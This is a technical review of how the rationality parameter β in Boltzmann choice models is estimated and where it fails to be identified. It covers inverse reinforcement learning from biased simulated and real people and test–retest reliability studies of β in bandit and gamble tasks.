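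A further problem is that people seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward that arrives after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. They prove that when people discount this way, their choices generally do not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, however many choices the researcher collects.

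### Separating goals from irrationality

So far, the learner has been given at least the general form of the person's errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner is given the person's behaviour in every situation and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner.

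Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Take a man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday. At least three odd explanations fit him perfectly:

- He wants nothing at all, and his planner produces ticket-buying whatever his goals are.
- He wants precisely to do whatever he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants precisely to avoid doing whatever he does, and he gets it wrong every time.

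Most people would say instead that he wants to be rich and overestimates his chances. Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, does not rule out the odd explanations. These are among the simplest of all when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The program for each odd explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, whereas the program for the sensible explanation must also describe how the man misjudges probabilities.

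They also show that reversing the sign of the reward function in a sensible explanation, and reversing the planner to match, gives an explanation that is about equally simple. In the Boltzmann model, for example, changing β to −β and r to −r leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person who tends to choose what she likes from one who tends to choose what she hates. A robot that mistook the first person for the second would pursue the outcomes she hates.

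The proofs apply only to programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on the language, and in a sufficiently contrived one the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are complicated. One example is anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influence what they will pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change after a little argument.

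One objection is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour.

A researcher who fits a Boltzmann model with a positive β assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In ordinary use, this fixes the sign of the rewards and rules out the reversed explanation, in which people tend to choose what they value least. But the assumption comes from the researcher, not from the observed choices. It is sensible for everyday choices such as soups or cafés, and much less so where habit, addiction or a hidden menu option may be involved.

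### What β measures when the rewards are known

Suppose now that the researcher does know the rewards, perhaps because the person plays a game for points. If she makes n choices c₁, …, cₙ from the same menu, the logarithm of their probability is

log L(β) = β·Σ r(cᵢ) − n·log Σ exp(β·r(c))

where the first sum runs over her choices and the second over the menu. Differentiating with respect to β and setting the result to zero gives

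(1/n)·Σ r(cᵢ) = Σ P(c)·r(c)

The left side is the average reward she obtained, and the right side is the average reward the model predicts. The second derivative is −n times the variance of the reward under the model. This is negative unless all the options are equally good, so there is at most one finite solution.

The choices therefore affect the estimate only through their average reward. Jeon and colleagues built the same match between β and the average shortfall into their satisficing derivation, but the match holds even for people who do not choose as that derivation assumes. For example, three people might each face options worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with the first always choosing the 0.5 option, like the diner who always ordered the middle dish.

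| Behaviour | Repeat agreement | β if the researcher knows the rewards | Inference if the rewards are learned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the middle option | 100% | 0 | The middle option is best, and she never errs |
| Chooses at random | 33% | 0 | All three options are equally good |
| Tosses a coin between the best and the worst | 50% | 0 | The best and the worst are equally good, and she never takes the middle one |

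The rewards of all three people's choices average 0.5, the same as the average across the menu, so each person gets a β of 0. If the researcher also learns the rewards from the choices, the first person, who always picks the middle option, looks perfectly rational. This is because the best-fitting model gives the middle option the highest reward and makes β times the gap between that reward and the others as large as possible.

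The two procedures measure different things under the same name. With known rewards, β reflects how much a person gains from her choices, regardless of how regular they are. When the rewards are learned from those same choices, the fit reflects how concentrated the choices are, even if she gains little from them. A researcher who wants to call someone reliable has to decide which of these they mean.

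The gym member's behaviour can give very different estimates of her rationality. Leaving discounting aside, she can stay away (worth 0), join and go home (−1), or join and exercise (13), and she always joins and goes home. If the researcher treats these options as three whole paths, she always picks the worst one and her β is −∞. If the researcher treats them as successive actions, she gets the first decision right, with 13 at stake, and the second wrong, with 14 at stake. The two almost cancel, so her β is about −0.005, close to that of a random chooser. If the researcher instead learns the rewards from her behaviour, she appears perfectly rational.

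### The researcher's list of options

The right side of the equation also contains the set of options, which the researcher specifies. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and a person picks A 73% of the time. With these two options, β is 1. If the researcher instead lists B as ten near-copies, each worth 0, such as ten slightly different ways for a robot arm to knock over the same cup, the model's probability of A becomes exp(β)/(exp(β) + 10). The same 73% now gives a β of 3.3, although the person's behavior hasn't changed. β is higher because a random chooser would pick A only one time in eleven from the longer list, so 73% is further from random choice.

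In general, splitting the worse option into n copies adds log n to β. A robot's possible movements form a continuum, so someone has to decide how finely to divide it. If a finer grid doubles the number of bad movements but still includes only one good one, β rises by log 2, or about 0.69.

When the options are equally good, no value of β can correct the distortion caused by including similar options, as with the red and blue buses. In an example from *LESS is More*, adding paths to the right of an obstacle sharply reduces the Boltzmann model's predicted chance of a path on the left. Discounting similar paths, as the paper proposes, largely avoids this problem, but the predictions still depend on the researcher's judgement, now about which features to use to measure similarity rather than which paths to list.

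The list may also contain options that the person never considered. Suppose a new road is worth 2, the old road 1 and a detour 0. A driver who hasn't heard of the new road takes the old one 88% of the time and the detour 12%. Her β is 2 if the list includes only the roads she knows. If the researcher adds the new road, the driver's average reward of 0.88 is below the list's unweighted average of 1, and her β drops to −0.18. She then appears to slightly prefer worse routes, only because she didn't know about the new road.

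*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, classifies mismatches between the options a person had and the options a robot believes she had. It finds that the classes differ in how they affect the inferred reward. Some neither help nor harm the inference on average. For instance, when both sets of options contain the truly best one, an error in one direction has a counterpart with the opposite effect.

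The worst cases arise when the person's list of options lacks the best one, and her list and the one the robot assumes she has each contain options that the other lacks. In simulations, a person crosses a grid with patches of lava. Suppose she can choose only between two long routes and takes the one with less lava. If the robot compares her route with shorter routes with less lava that were never open to her, the simplest explanation for her choice is that she prefers longer routes and more lava.

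### A person who is still learning what she likes

All of this assumes that the person knows her own rewards. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try comedies, documentaries and westerns before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices while she is still learning what she likes.

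Their weaker assumption is that she has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that the average reward she misses per film, compared with always watching the best kind, shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn her favourite by guessing that she likes whatever she watched last. These guesses do almost as well as she does, so they improve as she improves.

But the observer can't count on learning anything else. If the viewer watches only thrillers from the first night on, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like every genre equally. Her record is the same in both cases, and she has no regret in either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this assumption no method can guarantee that its errors about her full set of rewards will shrink.

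Their stronger assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a fixed β and her current estimates of the rewards, and that the estimates approach the truth fast enough. Her mistakes are now useful, because how often she watches the second-best genre indicates how close it is to the best. The observer estimates the reward of genre a from its share p(a) of her viewing so far:

r(a) = (1/β)·[log p(a) − average of log p over all genres] + constant

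Once she has watched every genre at least once, the observer can use the formula, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound its total error. If she learns fast enough and no genre becomes too rare, the average error goes to zero. But the formula includes the factor 1/β, so the observer must already know β. If the observer uses a β half the true value, every inferred gap is twice as large as it should be, which is the scale ambiguity again.

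A fitted β can also mislead when a person is still learning what she likes. Suppose a viewer's reward is 1 unit higher for thrillers than for comedies, and her β is always 2. In the first month she believes the gap is only 0.25, so she picks the thriller 62% of the time. Later she knows the true gap and picks it 88% of the time. A researcher who knows the true gap but overlooks her learning will estimate a β of 0.5 at first and 2 later, as though she had become four times as rational. Pooling equal numbers of choices from the two periods gives an estimate of 1.1, which doesn't fit her choices in either period.

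Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a person in their model chooses exactly by the Boltzmann formula only if she eventually estimates her own rewards perfectly. The model therefore does not cover people who never fully learn what they like.

### Ways to separate β from the rewards

To separate β from the reward gap, a researcher needs information from outside the choices or an assumption that does the same job.

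A researcher can estimate β by giving a person a known goal, called a calibration reward, such as collecting points, and measuring how well she pursues it. If two options differ by one point and she picks the better one 80% of the time, her β is 1.39 per point. If she then chooses one café over another 80% of the time, this β implies that she values it one point more. Researchers have tried this approach on simulated people. It assumes that she adopts the goal and that her β is the same when she chooses cafés. If her β for cafés is half as large, the real gap is two points, and the researcher cannot detect the error from her café choices.

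A more ambitious version has a program learn the person's whole way of planning, including her biases, before it infers what she wants. Shah and colleagues tested such a two-step method in 2019 and concluded that it faces significant practical challenges, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

Another remedy is to fix the scale of the rewards by assumption. Virk and colleagues model each player's payoffs as a weighted sum of known features and require the norm of the weight vector to equal a set number, usually 1. They prove that this constraint determines both the weights and the temperature if the players' behaviour is not uniformly random and contains enough information to determine the relative weights. The estimation errors then shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations.

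If the assumed length of the reward weight vector is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor. In one simulation, the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, so a researcher who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4, or a β of 2.5 instead of 0.5. The relative weights would still be correct, which may be all that someone predicting behaviour needs. They aren't enough for comparing how rational people are, because giving everyone the same length assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

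If the options have prices, a researcher can use money as a more familiar scale, expressing the rewards in pounds and estimating β per pound. This assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. A rich shopper who ignores a saving of 50p will get a lower β than a poor shopper who takes it, even if both choose exactly as they should.

Choice shares alone cannot reveal which option someone prefers unless the researcher assumes something about the shape of the noise, because lopsided noise can make her pick the worse option more than half the time. *Time Will Tell* (2021), by the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, shows that response times can reveal her preference. People decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so the economists assume that her decision time falls as the gap in utility, noise included, grows. Under this assumption, if A stays ahead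 of B as her choices are counted from the fastest to the slowest, she prefers A, whatever the shape of the noise.

That result concerns the direction of a preference. Separating β from the reward gap Δr requires a more specific model, such as the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, with random jitter, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold at distance a from its starting point. If the jitter has a variance of 1 per second, the chance of picking the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2av)) and the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av). The product 2av takes the place of β·Δr, and the threshold a represents the person's caution.

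| Person | Speed v | Threshold a | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a weak preference | 0.5 | 1.39 | 80% | 1.66 seconds |
| Careless, with a strong preference | 1 | 0.69 | 80% | 0.42 seconds |

The two people have the same choice shares and the same repeat agreement, but the careful one takes four times as long. The researcher must first subtract the time each spends reading the question and pressing the button. Even then, v depends both on the reward gap and on how quickly a person turns a given gap into evidence, so a fast thinker with a weak preference can have the same v as a slow thinker with a strong one. Comparing reward gaps between people therefore requires assuming that they think equally fast. The model also assumes that people weigh the options each time, so someone who answers at once from habit will appear to have a strong preference.

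## Tests on simulated people with known biases

A researcher who fits β to a real person has little to check it against, because the person's true rewards are unknown. Asking the person may not help, since the biases that distort people's behaviour can also distort their answers. The researcher also can't choose which biases the person has. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give these reasons for using simulated people instead. A simulated person is a program whose reward function and bias are written by the researcher, who can then compare what a learner infers from its behaviour with the truth.

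Most of the biases in this research are changes to a single calculation. A planner who makes no mistakes works out the value of a situation s as

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′)·[r + γ·V(s′)]

where P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, r is the reward along the way and γ, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts. Putting Boltzmann choice in place of the maximum gives the usual noisy chooser with a given β. The other biases alter other parts of the formula.

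| Bias | Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | γ is too low | Later rewards count for too little |
| Extremal bias | A maximum replaces the sum of present and future reward | The person judges a plan by its best moment |
| Optimism | P(s′) is multiplied by exp(τ × value of the outcome) and rescaled | Good outcomes seem too likely |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) is raised to a power above 1 and rescaled | Likely outcomes seem almost certain |
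| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses get a separate weight | Losses can loom larger than gains |

For example, if a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, an optimist with τ = 2 believes she has an 88% chance of winning.

### A bias mistaken for a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a man who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats his errors as random noise may predict his smoking very well but still infer his values incorrectly. This concern motivates the tests of β and predates them.

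The simulated people discount hyperbolically, so their preferences can change as a temptation gets closer. How such a person plans depends on whether she foresees this change, as Skalse and Abate also point out. Alice doesn't foresee it. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

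In one test, a simulated person ended up with doughnuts on two of three walks and at the café on the other. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. A model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Three walks gave only weak support for this conclusion, but the support grew stronger when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, so the inferred preference depended partly on the prior for β.

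A researcher who treats each walk as a single choice, and knows that the café is better by 1, will fit a β of −0.69. This makes the walker look anti-rational, like the commuter who kept to the old road.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of walks like Alice's and Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. The raters had already seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, so their ratings weren't based on these walks alone. Still, they favored systematic explanations for the detours, which a model with only random noise can't provide.

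Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and measured how badly a learner did when it assumed that all of them were Boltzmann choosers with β = 10. The learner often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one of their grids, for example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward because the larger one lies beyond her planning horizon, and the learner infers that the two are worth about the same.

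In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did better than the Boltzmann learner. Even a learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better.

### People who reveal more by choosing badly

Chan and colleagues found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, contrary to their expectation. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and gave the learner 64 candidate reward functions and the correct model of the person. For every bias except prospect bias, there was at least one strength at which behaviour revealed more about the person's rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did. Behaviour with ordinary Boltzmann noise at β = 10 was among the most informative.

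A proof with a single decision shows why. Option A is worth some positive whole number θ and option B is worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes A, so her choices show only that θ is positive. A Boltzmann chooser sometimes takes B, but less often the larger θ is, so with enough choices a learner that knows β can work out θ from how often she takes B.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Guessing would give the correct weight a probability of 25%. The learner did no better than that after observing a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because such drivers merged in the same way whatever their weights. For a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the learner typically gave the correct weight a probability of 50%. These drivers went off the road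 to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behavior revealed more about the weight.

β is an awkward measure of a person. Someone with a lower β makes more mistakes when the rewards are known, but her choices do not always reveal less about what she wants.

### Small errors in the model

Nobody has an exact model of a real person, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, there is always some tiny departure from the assumed model that causes a large error in the inferred reward.

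For example, suppose donors can give any sum up to £100, to the penny. Mean donors follow the Boltzmann model with one exception: they give exactly £90.17 one time in 1,000, when the model predicts one time in 20,000. Generous donors give that sum one time in 5,000. Mean donors are therefore five times as likely as generous donors to give £90.17, but under the learner's model they are only a quarter as likely. A learner that sees a single gift of £90.17 will wrongly take it as evidence that the donor is generous. The example works only because the learner happens to see a gift that mean donors rarely make, and Hong and colleagues accept that such cases are contrived.

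The paper's upper limit on the error in the inferred reward requires an assumption about how choices respond to rewards, roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate lover more likely to choose vanilla. Under this assumption, the average squared error is at most (2/c)·D, where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations she encounters, and c measures how sharply her choices discriminate between reward functions. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error.

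However, the limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound D for a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9. A person could stay within that bound while always taking actions that the model gives a 1 in 9,000 chance.

Hong and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging than the bound. They tried short-sighted walkers, walkers who underestimated the risk of slipping, and pilots in Lunar Lander (a video game about landing a spacecraft) who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's finding that no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe in general applies to a harder problem. Hong and colleagues assume that the choices single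 out one reward function, and their learners had to infer only one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. This leaves far fewer ways to go wrong than considering every possible reward function.

### Fitting β to biased people

Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann learner used the same β for everyone, so the harm could have come from the value of β as well as from the Boltzmann formula. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether fitting β helps.

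The simulated people walked across ten-by-ten grids of tiles in four colours, and the reward function gave the value of stepping on each colour. Each person first gave five responses for each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards, and the learner fitted β to these 20 responses. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five more responses. For comparison, a default learner assumed β = 1, and an "oracle" used the exact model of the person. The score was regret, the share of the possible improvement over a random walk that a robot loses by pursuing the inferred rewards. A regret of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than random.

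When the simulated people were noisy but unbiased, the learner with the fitted β did about as well as the oracle. It did clearly better than the default when people were much noisier than the default β implied. Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases, so that no value of β described them correctly. Fitting β to demonstrations lowered regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, each plus or minus about 0.1.

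The benefit of fitting β also depended on the type of response. Fitting β still helped when myopic people compared two finished walks instead of demonstrating one. When they only told a moving robot where to stop, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

A single β cannot capture optimism, because the fitted β changes with the goal. Suppose a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise, and there is also a safe road. The optimist with τ = 2 values the shortcut at 0.88, although it is worth 0.5. If the safe road is worth 0.4, the shortcut is better and her choices fit a β of 4.8. If the safe road is worth 0.6, she still tends to choose the shortcut, and her β is −2.8. Her bias is the same in both cases, but a β fitted to one would be useless in the other.

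β can be untrustworthy even when it stays the same across goals and the formula fits closely. Ghosal and colleagues checked both properties with a discount factor of 0.1, which makes a reward three steps away count for a thousandth of its value. β hardly varied between goals and the Boltzmann model fitted almost perfectly, but the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle.

Almost every candidate reward function fitted the behaviour equally well. In an extreme case, someone who looks so little ahead that she wanders at random will have a β of 0 for every goal, and the formula with β = 0 describes her exactly. Her β is perfectly stable, but her steps give no evidence of where she would like to go. A β may therefore be stable and fit a person's behaviour well even when her preferences cannot be recovered from it.

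### Guessing too high or too low

A researcher who can't calibrate β has to guess it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low. They argue in three steps.

1. If the person always makes the best choice, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes.
2. As the assumed β rises, the learner puts its belief on fewer reward functions and becomes more confident.
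3. If the person makes a mistake that costs her an amount d, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most exp(−β·d). With d = 1, this limit is 61% at an assumed β of 0.5 but only 0.7% at 5, so the learner will reject the truth on the strength of one slip.

The first step is weaker evidence than it may appear, because at an assumed β of 0 every reward function fits equally well and the true one merely ties with all the others. Assuming a low β avoids false confidence but also discards information.

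The simulations still support the advice. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. For unbiased demonstrators, setting the default too low barely increased the robot's regret, although the inferred reward values were further from the true ones.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) asked the same question using a newer method that estimates a probability distribution over reward functions. They chose four values of β, from random to optimal behaviour, and had the learner assume each value for each kind of expert. They ran this with 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learner and the expert gave to the truly best action.

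With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true value. With more data, β accounted for more of the variation in the results, and a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. All the experts followed the Boltzmann formula, so the test doesn't cover systematic biases. It also measured predicted actions, not how much reward a robot would lose.

A robot that guesses β too low can make worse choices about what feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three underrated the comparisons and asked for less useful kinds of feedback. In general, demonstrations were the most informative for people with a high β and comparisons for people with a low one, because a careless person has far more ways to go wrong in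 a demonstration than in a choice between two options.

### Why a wrong β does harm here

According to Skalse and Abate's theorem, a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies. In these simulations, however, a wrong β made inference worse, even for simulated people who follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. The results are compatible because the theorem's learner has unlimited data and can compensate for a wrong β by scaling all the rewards by the same factor, but the simulated learners could not always do this.

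In Ghosal and colleagues' grids, the learner considered only reward functions whose squared values add up to 1, which fixed the overall size of the rewards. A simpler example has plain, red and blue tiles, with plain tiles fixed at 0, and a walker with a β of 0.2 who values red at 1 and blue at 0. She picks red over either of the others 55% of the time and has no preference between blue and plain. A learner that assumes β = 1 and is free to rescale the rewards infers 0.2 for red and 0 for blue, which differ from her values only in scale. If the squares have to add up to 1, the same learner's best fit is 0.84 for red and 0.55 for blue, however many choices it sees. A robot that acted on this would make detours for blue tiles that she doesn't care about. Assuming too low a β also distorts the rewards. At 0.05, the best fit is 0.93 for red and −0.37 for blue.

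Bajgar and colleagues' prior in the gridworlds imposes a softer version of the same restriction. It is a bell curve with a fixed centre and width, so inferring unusually large rewards is possible but takes more evidence.

Small samples add to the problem. When the same walker chooses five times between red and plain, she picks plain more often than red in 41% of such series. If she picks plain three times and red twice, a learner that knows the gap is 1 but not its direction will wrongly favor plain, at odds of 1.2 to 1 if it correctly assumes β = 0.2 and about 150 to 1 if it assumes β = 5. Unlimited data would remove the misleading series, but not the restriction on the size of the rewards.

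Rescaling the reward can't make up for a wrong β when a robot learns from several types of feedback and the person's real β differs between them. If the robot assumes a β of 1 for someone whose real values are 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, no single change of scale can correct both.

For people with a real bias, the theorem offers no protection in the first place.

### The same tasks with real people

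Simulations can't show which biases real people have or how strong they are, because the programmer chooses the biases. Their strength matters a great deal. Moderate short-sightedness made it easier to infer what Chan and colleagues' simulated drivers wanted, but severe short-sightedness made this almost impossible for Ghosal and colleagues' simulated walkers. Real people also have several biases at once, perhaps including some that nobody has described yet.

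Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side. Because this error is systematic, a learner that assumes near-perfect flying is likely to place the pad too close to the crash. The error in the inferred position fell as Hong and colleagues made the assumed pilot more like the human one, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the inferred position. However, pooling the players hides any differences between them, which a measure of individual consistency would have to capture.

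Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people aged 21 to 58 on their coloured grids. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The learner fitted β on four of these and inferred the fifth, for 35 trials in all. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations compared with a default of 1 (p = 0.02). The improvement was clearer when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

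The demonstrations were designed to be hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing, whereas the comparisons had no time limit. The low β for demonstrations may therefore reflect the difficulty of the controls as much as the players' consistency. The screen also showed the values of the colours throughout. The study shows that β can carry over from one assigned goal to another in the same game, but none of the seven participants was pursuing their own preferences.

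## How stable the parameter is in repeated-choice experiments

Psychologists often measure β with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among a few options and has to learn by trial and error which one pays best. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) had each player make 160 choices between paired pictures. In half of the rounds, players could win money, and the better picture of a pair paid out 70% or 80% of the time. In the other half, they tried to avoid losses. Players earned a small bonus for good choices.

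The standard model of such a player has two steps. After each round, she moves her estimate Q of the option she chose towards the payout r that she has just received:

new Q = Q + α·(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the participant moves her reward estimates. She then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using these estimates in place of the true rewards. The researcher looks for the α and β that make her actual choices most probable.

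The payouts serve as a calibration reward, and the model accounts for the player's learning. In a short record, however, different combinations of the learning rate α and the rationality parameter β can predict the same choices. If both estimates start at 0 and option A pays 1 on its first try, a player with α = 0.5 and β = 2 will next pick A 73% of the time, and so will a player with α = 0.1 and β = 10. Only a longer record can distinguish them. After ten wins in a row on A, the first player picks it 88% of the time and the second 99.9%.

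Many of these models replace β with a "reward sensitivity" that multiplies every payout before the player learns from it. If the player's estimates start at zero, doubling the sensitivity doubles all of them, which has the same effect on choices as doubling β. Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, use the symbol β for reward sensitivity and point out that it also captures how random the choices are. This is the familiar ambiguity between β and the reward gap. It matters in psychiatry because researchers hope to use reward sensitivity as a marker of apathy or loss of pleasure, but a low score could equally come from a patient who enjoys winning and chooses erratically.

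### The same people, tested again

If β were a trait, like height or extraversion, people should get roughly the same score each time. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

It is 1 if people's scores differ but each person's score stays the same, and about 0 if knowing who someone is doesn't help you predict her score.

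Researchers have tried this with quite different tasks. Besides the picture task, Schaaf and colleagues used reversal learning, in which the better of two shapes changes from time to time. Neuser and colleagues wrote a game for phones and computers in which players look for the more effective of two medicines against a virus. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) used a four-armed bandit whose chances of winning and losing drifted over time, and a series of choices between a sure sum and a 50–50 gamble, which required no learning. The task in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, by Bruder, Scharer and Peters (2021), also required no learning. People chose between a hypothetical €20 now and a larger sum later. The last task in the table, from *Improving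 the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* by Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), is a go/no-go task in which players watched robots on a conveyor belt and learned which types to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone.

| Study | Task | People | Time between sessions | ICC of β or its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Four-armed bandit | 47 | 2 weeks | 0.52 (reward), 0.45 (punishment) |
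| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Gambles | 49 | 2 weeks | 0.80 |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Two-armed bandit | 69 | 5 weeks | 0.08 to 0.52 |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Reversal learning | 47 | 5 weeks | about 0 to 0.71 |
| Neuser and colleagues | Medicine game | 384 | at least 2 hours, for 10 to 31 runs | about 0.34 |
| Bruder and colleagues | Money now or later | 34 | 1 to 19 days | 0.34 |
| Zorowitz and colleagues | Robots, original version | 103 at the start | 3 to 28 days | 0.87 (reward), 0.96 (punishment) |
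| Zorowitz and colleagues | Robots, redesigned | 110 at the start | 3 to 14 days | 0.98 (reward), 0.95 (punishment) |

The verbal labels for these numbers aren't much help, since 0.52 is "fair" on the scale Mkrtchian and colleagues use and "moderate" on the one Schaaf and colleagues use. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Neuser and colleagues asked their players how they felt before each run, and the ICC was 0.30 for alertness, 0.40 for happiness and 0.46 for stress, so β in that game was about as stable as the players' moods. Schaaf and colleagues gave their players a short personality questionnaire, which reached 0.67 to 0.93 over the same five weeks.

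Some of the instability comes from measurement error. A few hundred noisy choices give only a rough estimate of β, so even a player who never changed would get different scores. Schaaf and colleagues simulated 100 such players for each task and got ICCs for β of between 0.55 and 0.90, depending on the task and the fitting method. The real players' ICCs were lower in nearly every comparison. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that people really did play differently five weeks later. Some may have changed strategy altogether, for instance by giving up learning halfway through and sticking with one picture, which the model can represent only as a change in its parameters.

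The reliability of β also depends on the fitting method, sometimes greatly, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing the method. In one version of the model for reversal learning, the same choices by the same people gave an ICC of about 0.01 when the researchers fitted each player separately by maximum likelihood, and 0.71 when they added a prior that pulls unusual estimates towards those of the group. Mkrtchian and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 0.56 to 0.68, in the correlation between the two sessions' reward sensitivities when they estimated both sessions in a single model. The very high figures for the robots also come from a model that combines sessions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest of the table.

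The four-armed bandit model also had a lapse rate, the share of choices a player makes at random regardless of what they have learned. Of all the parameters, it is the closest to the everyday idea of carelessness, and its ICC was 0.01. Estimated lapse rates hardly differed between players, which tends to keep an ICC low, and the model could not reliably recover lapse rates even from simulated choices. The low ICC therefore doesn't show that players' carelessness changed between sessions.

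A more practical test is whether a player's parameters predict her later choices. Using each player's parameters from the first session, the bandit model assigned an average probability of 42% to the choices she made two weeks later, compared with 25% for guessing. But parameters for a typical member of the group predicted those choices about as well, so using her own gave no clear gain. For the gambles, the average probability was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, and a player's own parameters predicted better than the typical ones.

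The gambles therefore give the strongest evidence for β as a trait among the tasks that Mkrtchian and colleagues tried, but part of β's stability may come from stable attitudes to risk. The model for gambles usually assumes that a sum x is worth x^ρ to a person, where a ρ below 1 means that she avoids risk. Sums of up to £100 are worth between 0 and 10 to someone with ρ = 0.5, but between 0 and 100 to someone with ρ = 1. If the two choose about equally noisily, the first needs a β roughly ten times as high to offset her smaller values. People's attitudes to risk were stable in this study (ICC 0.78), and stable differences in ρ would produce stable differences in β even if everyone were equally consistent.

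### A steady preference with an unsteady β

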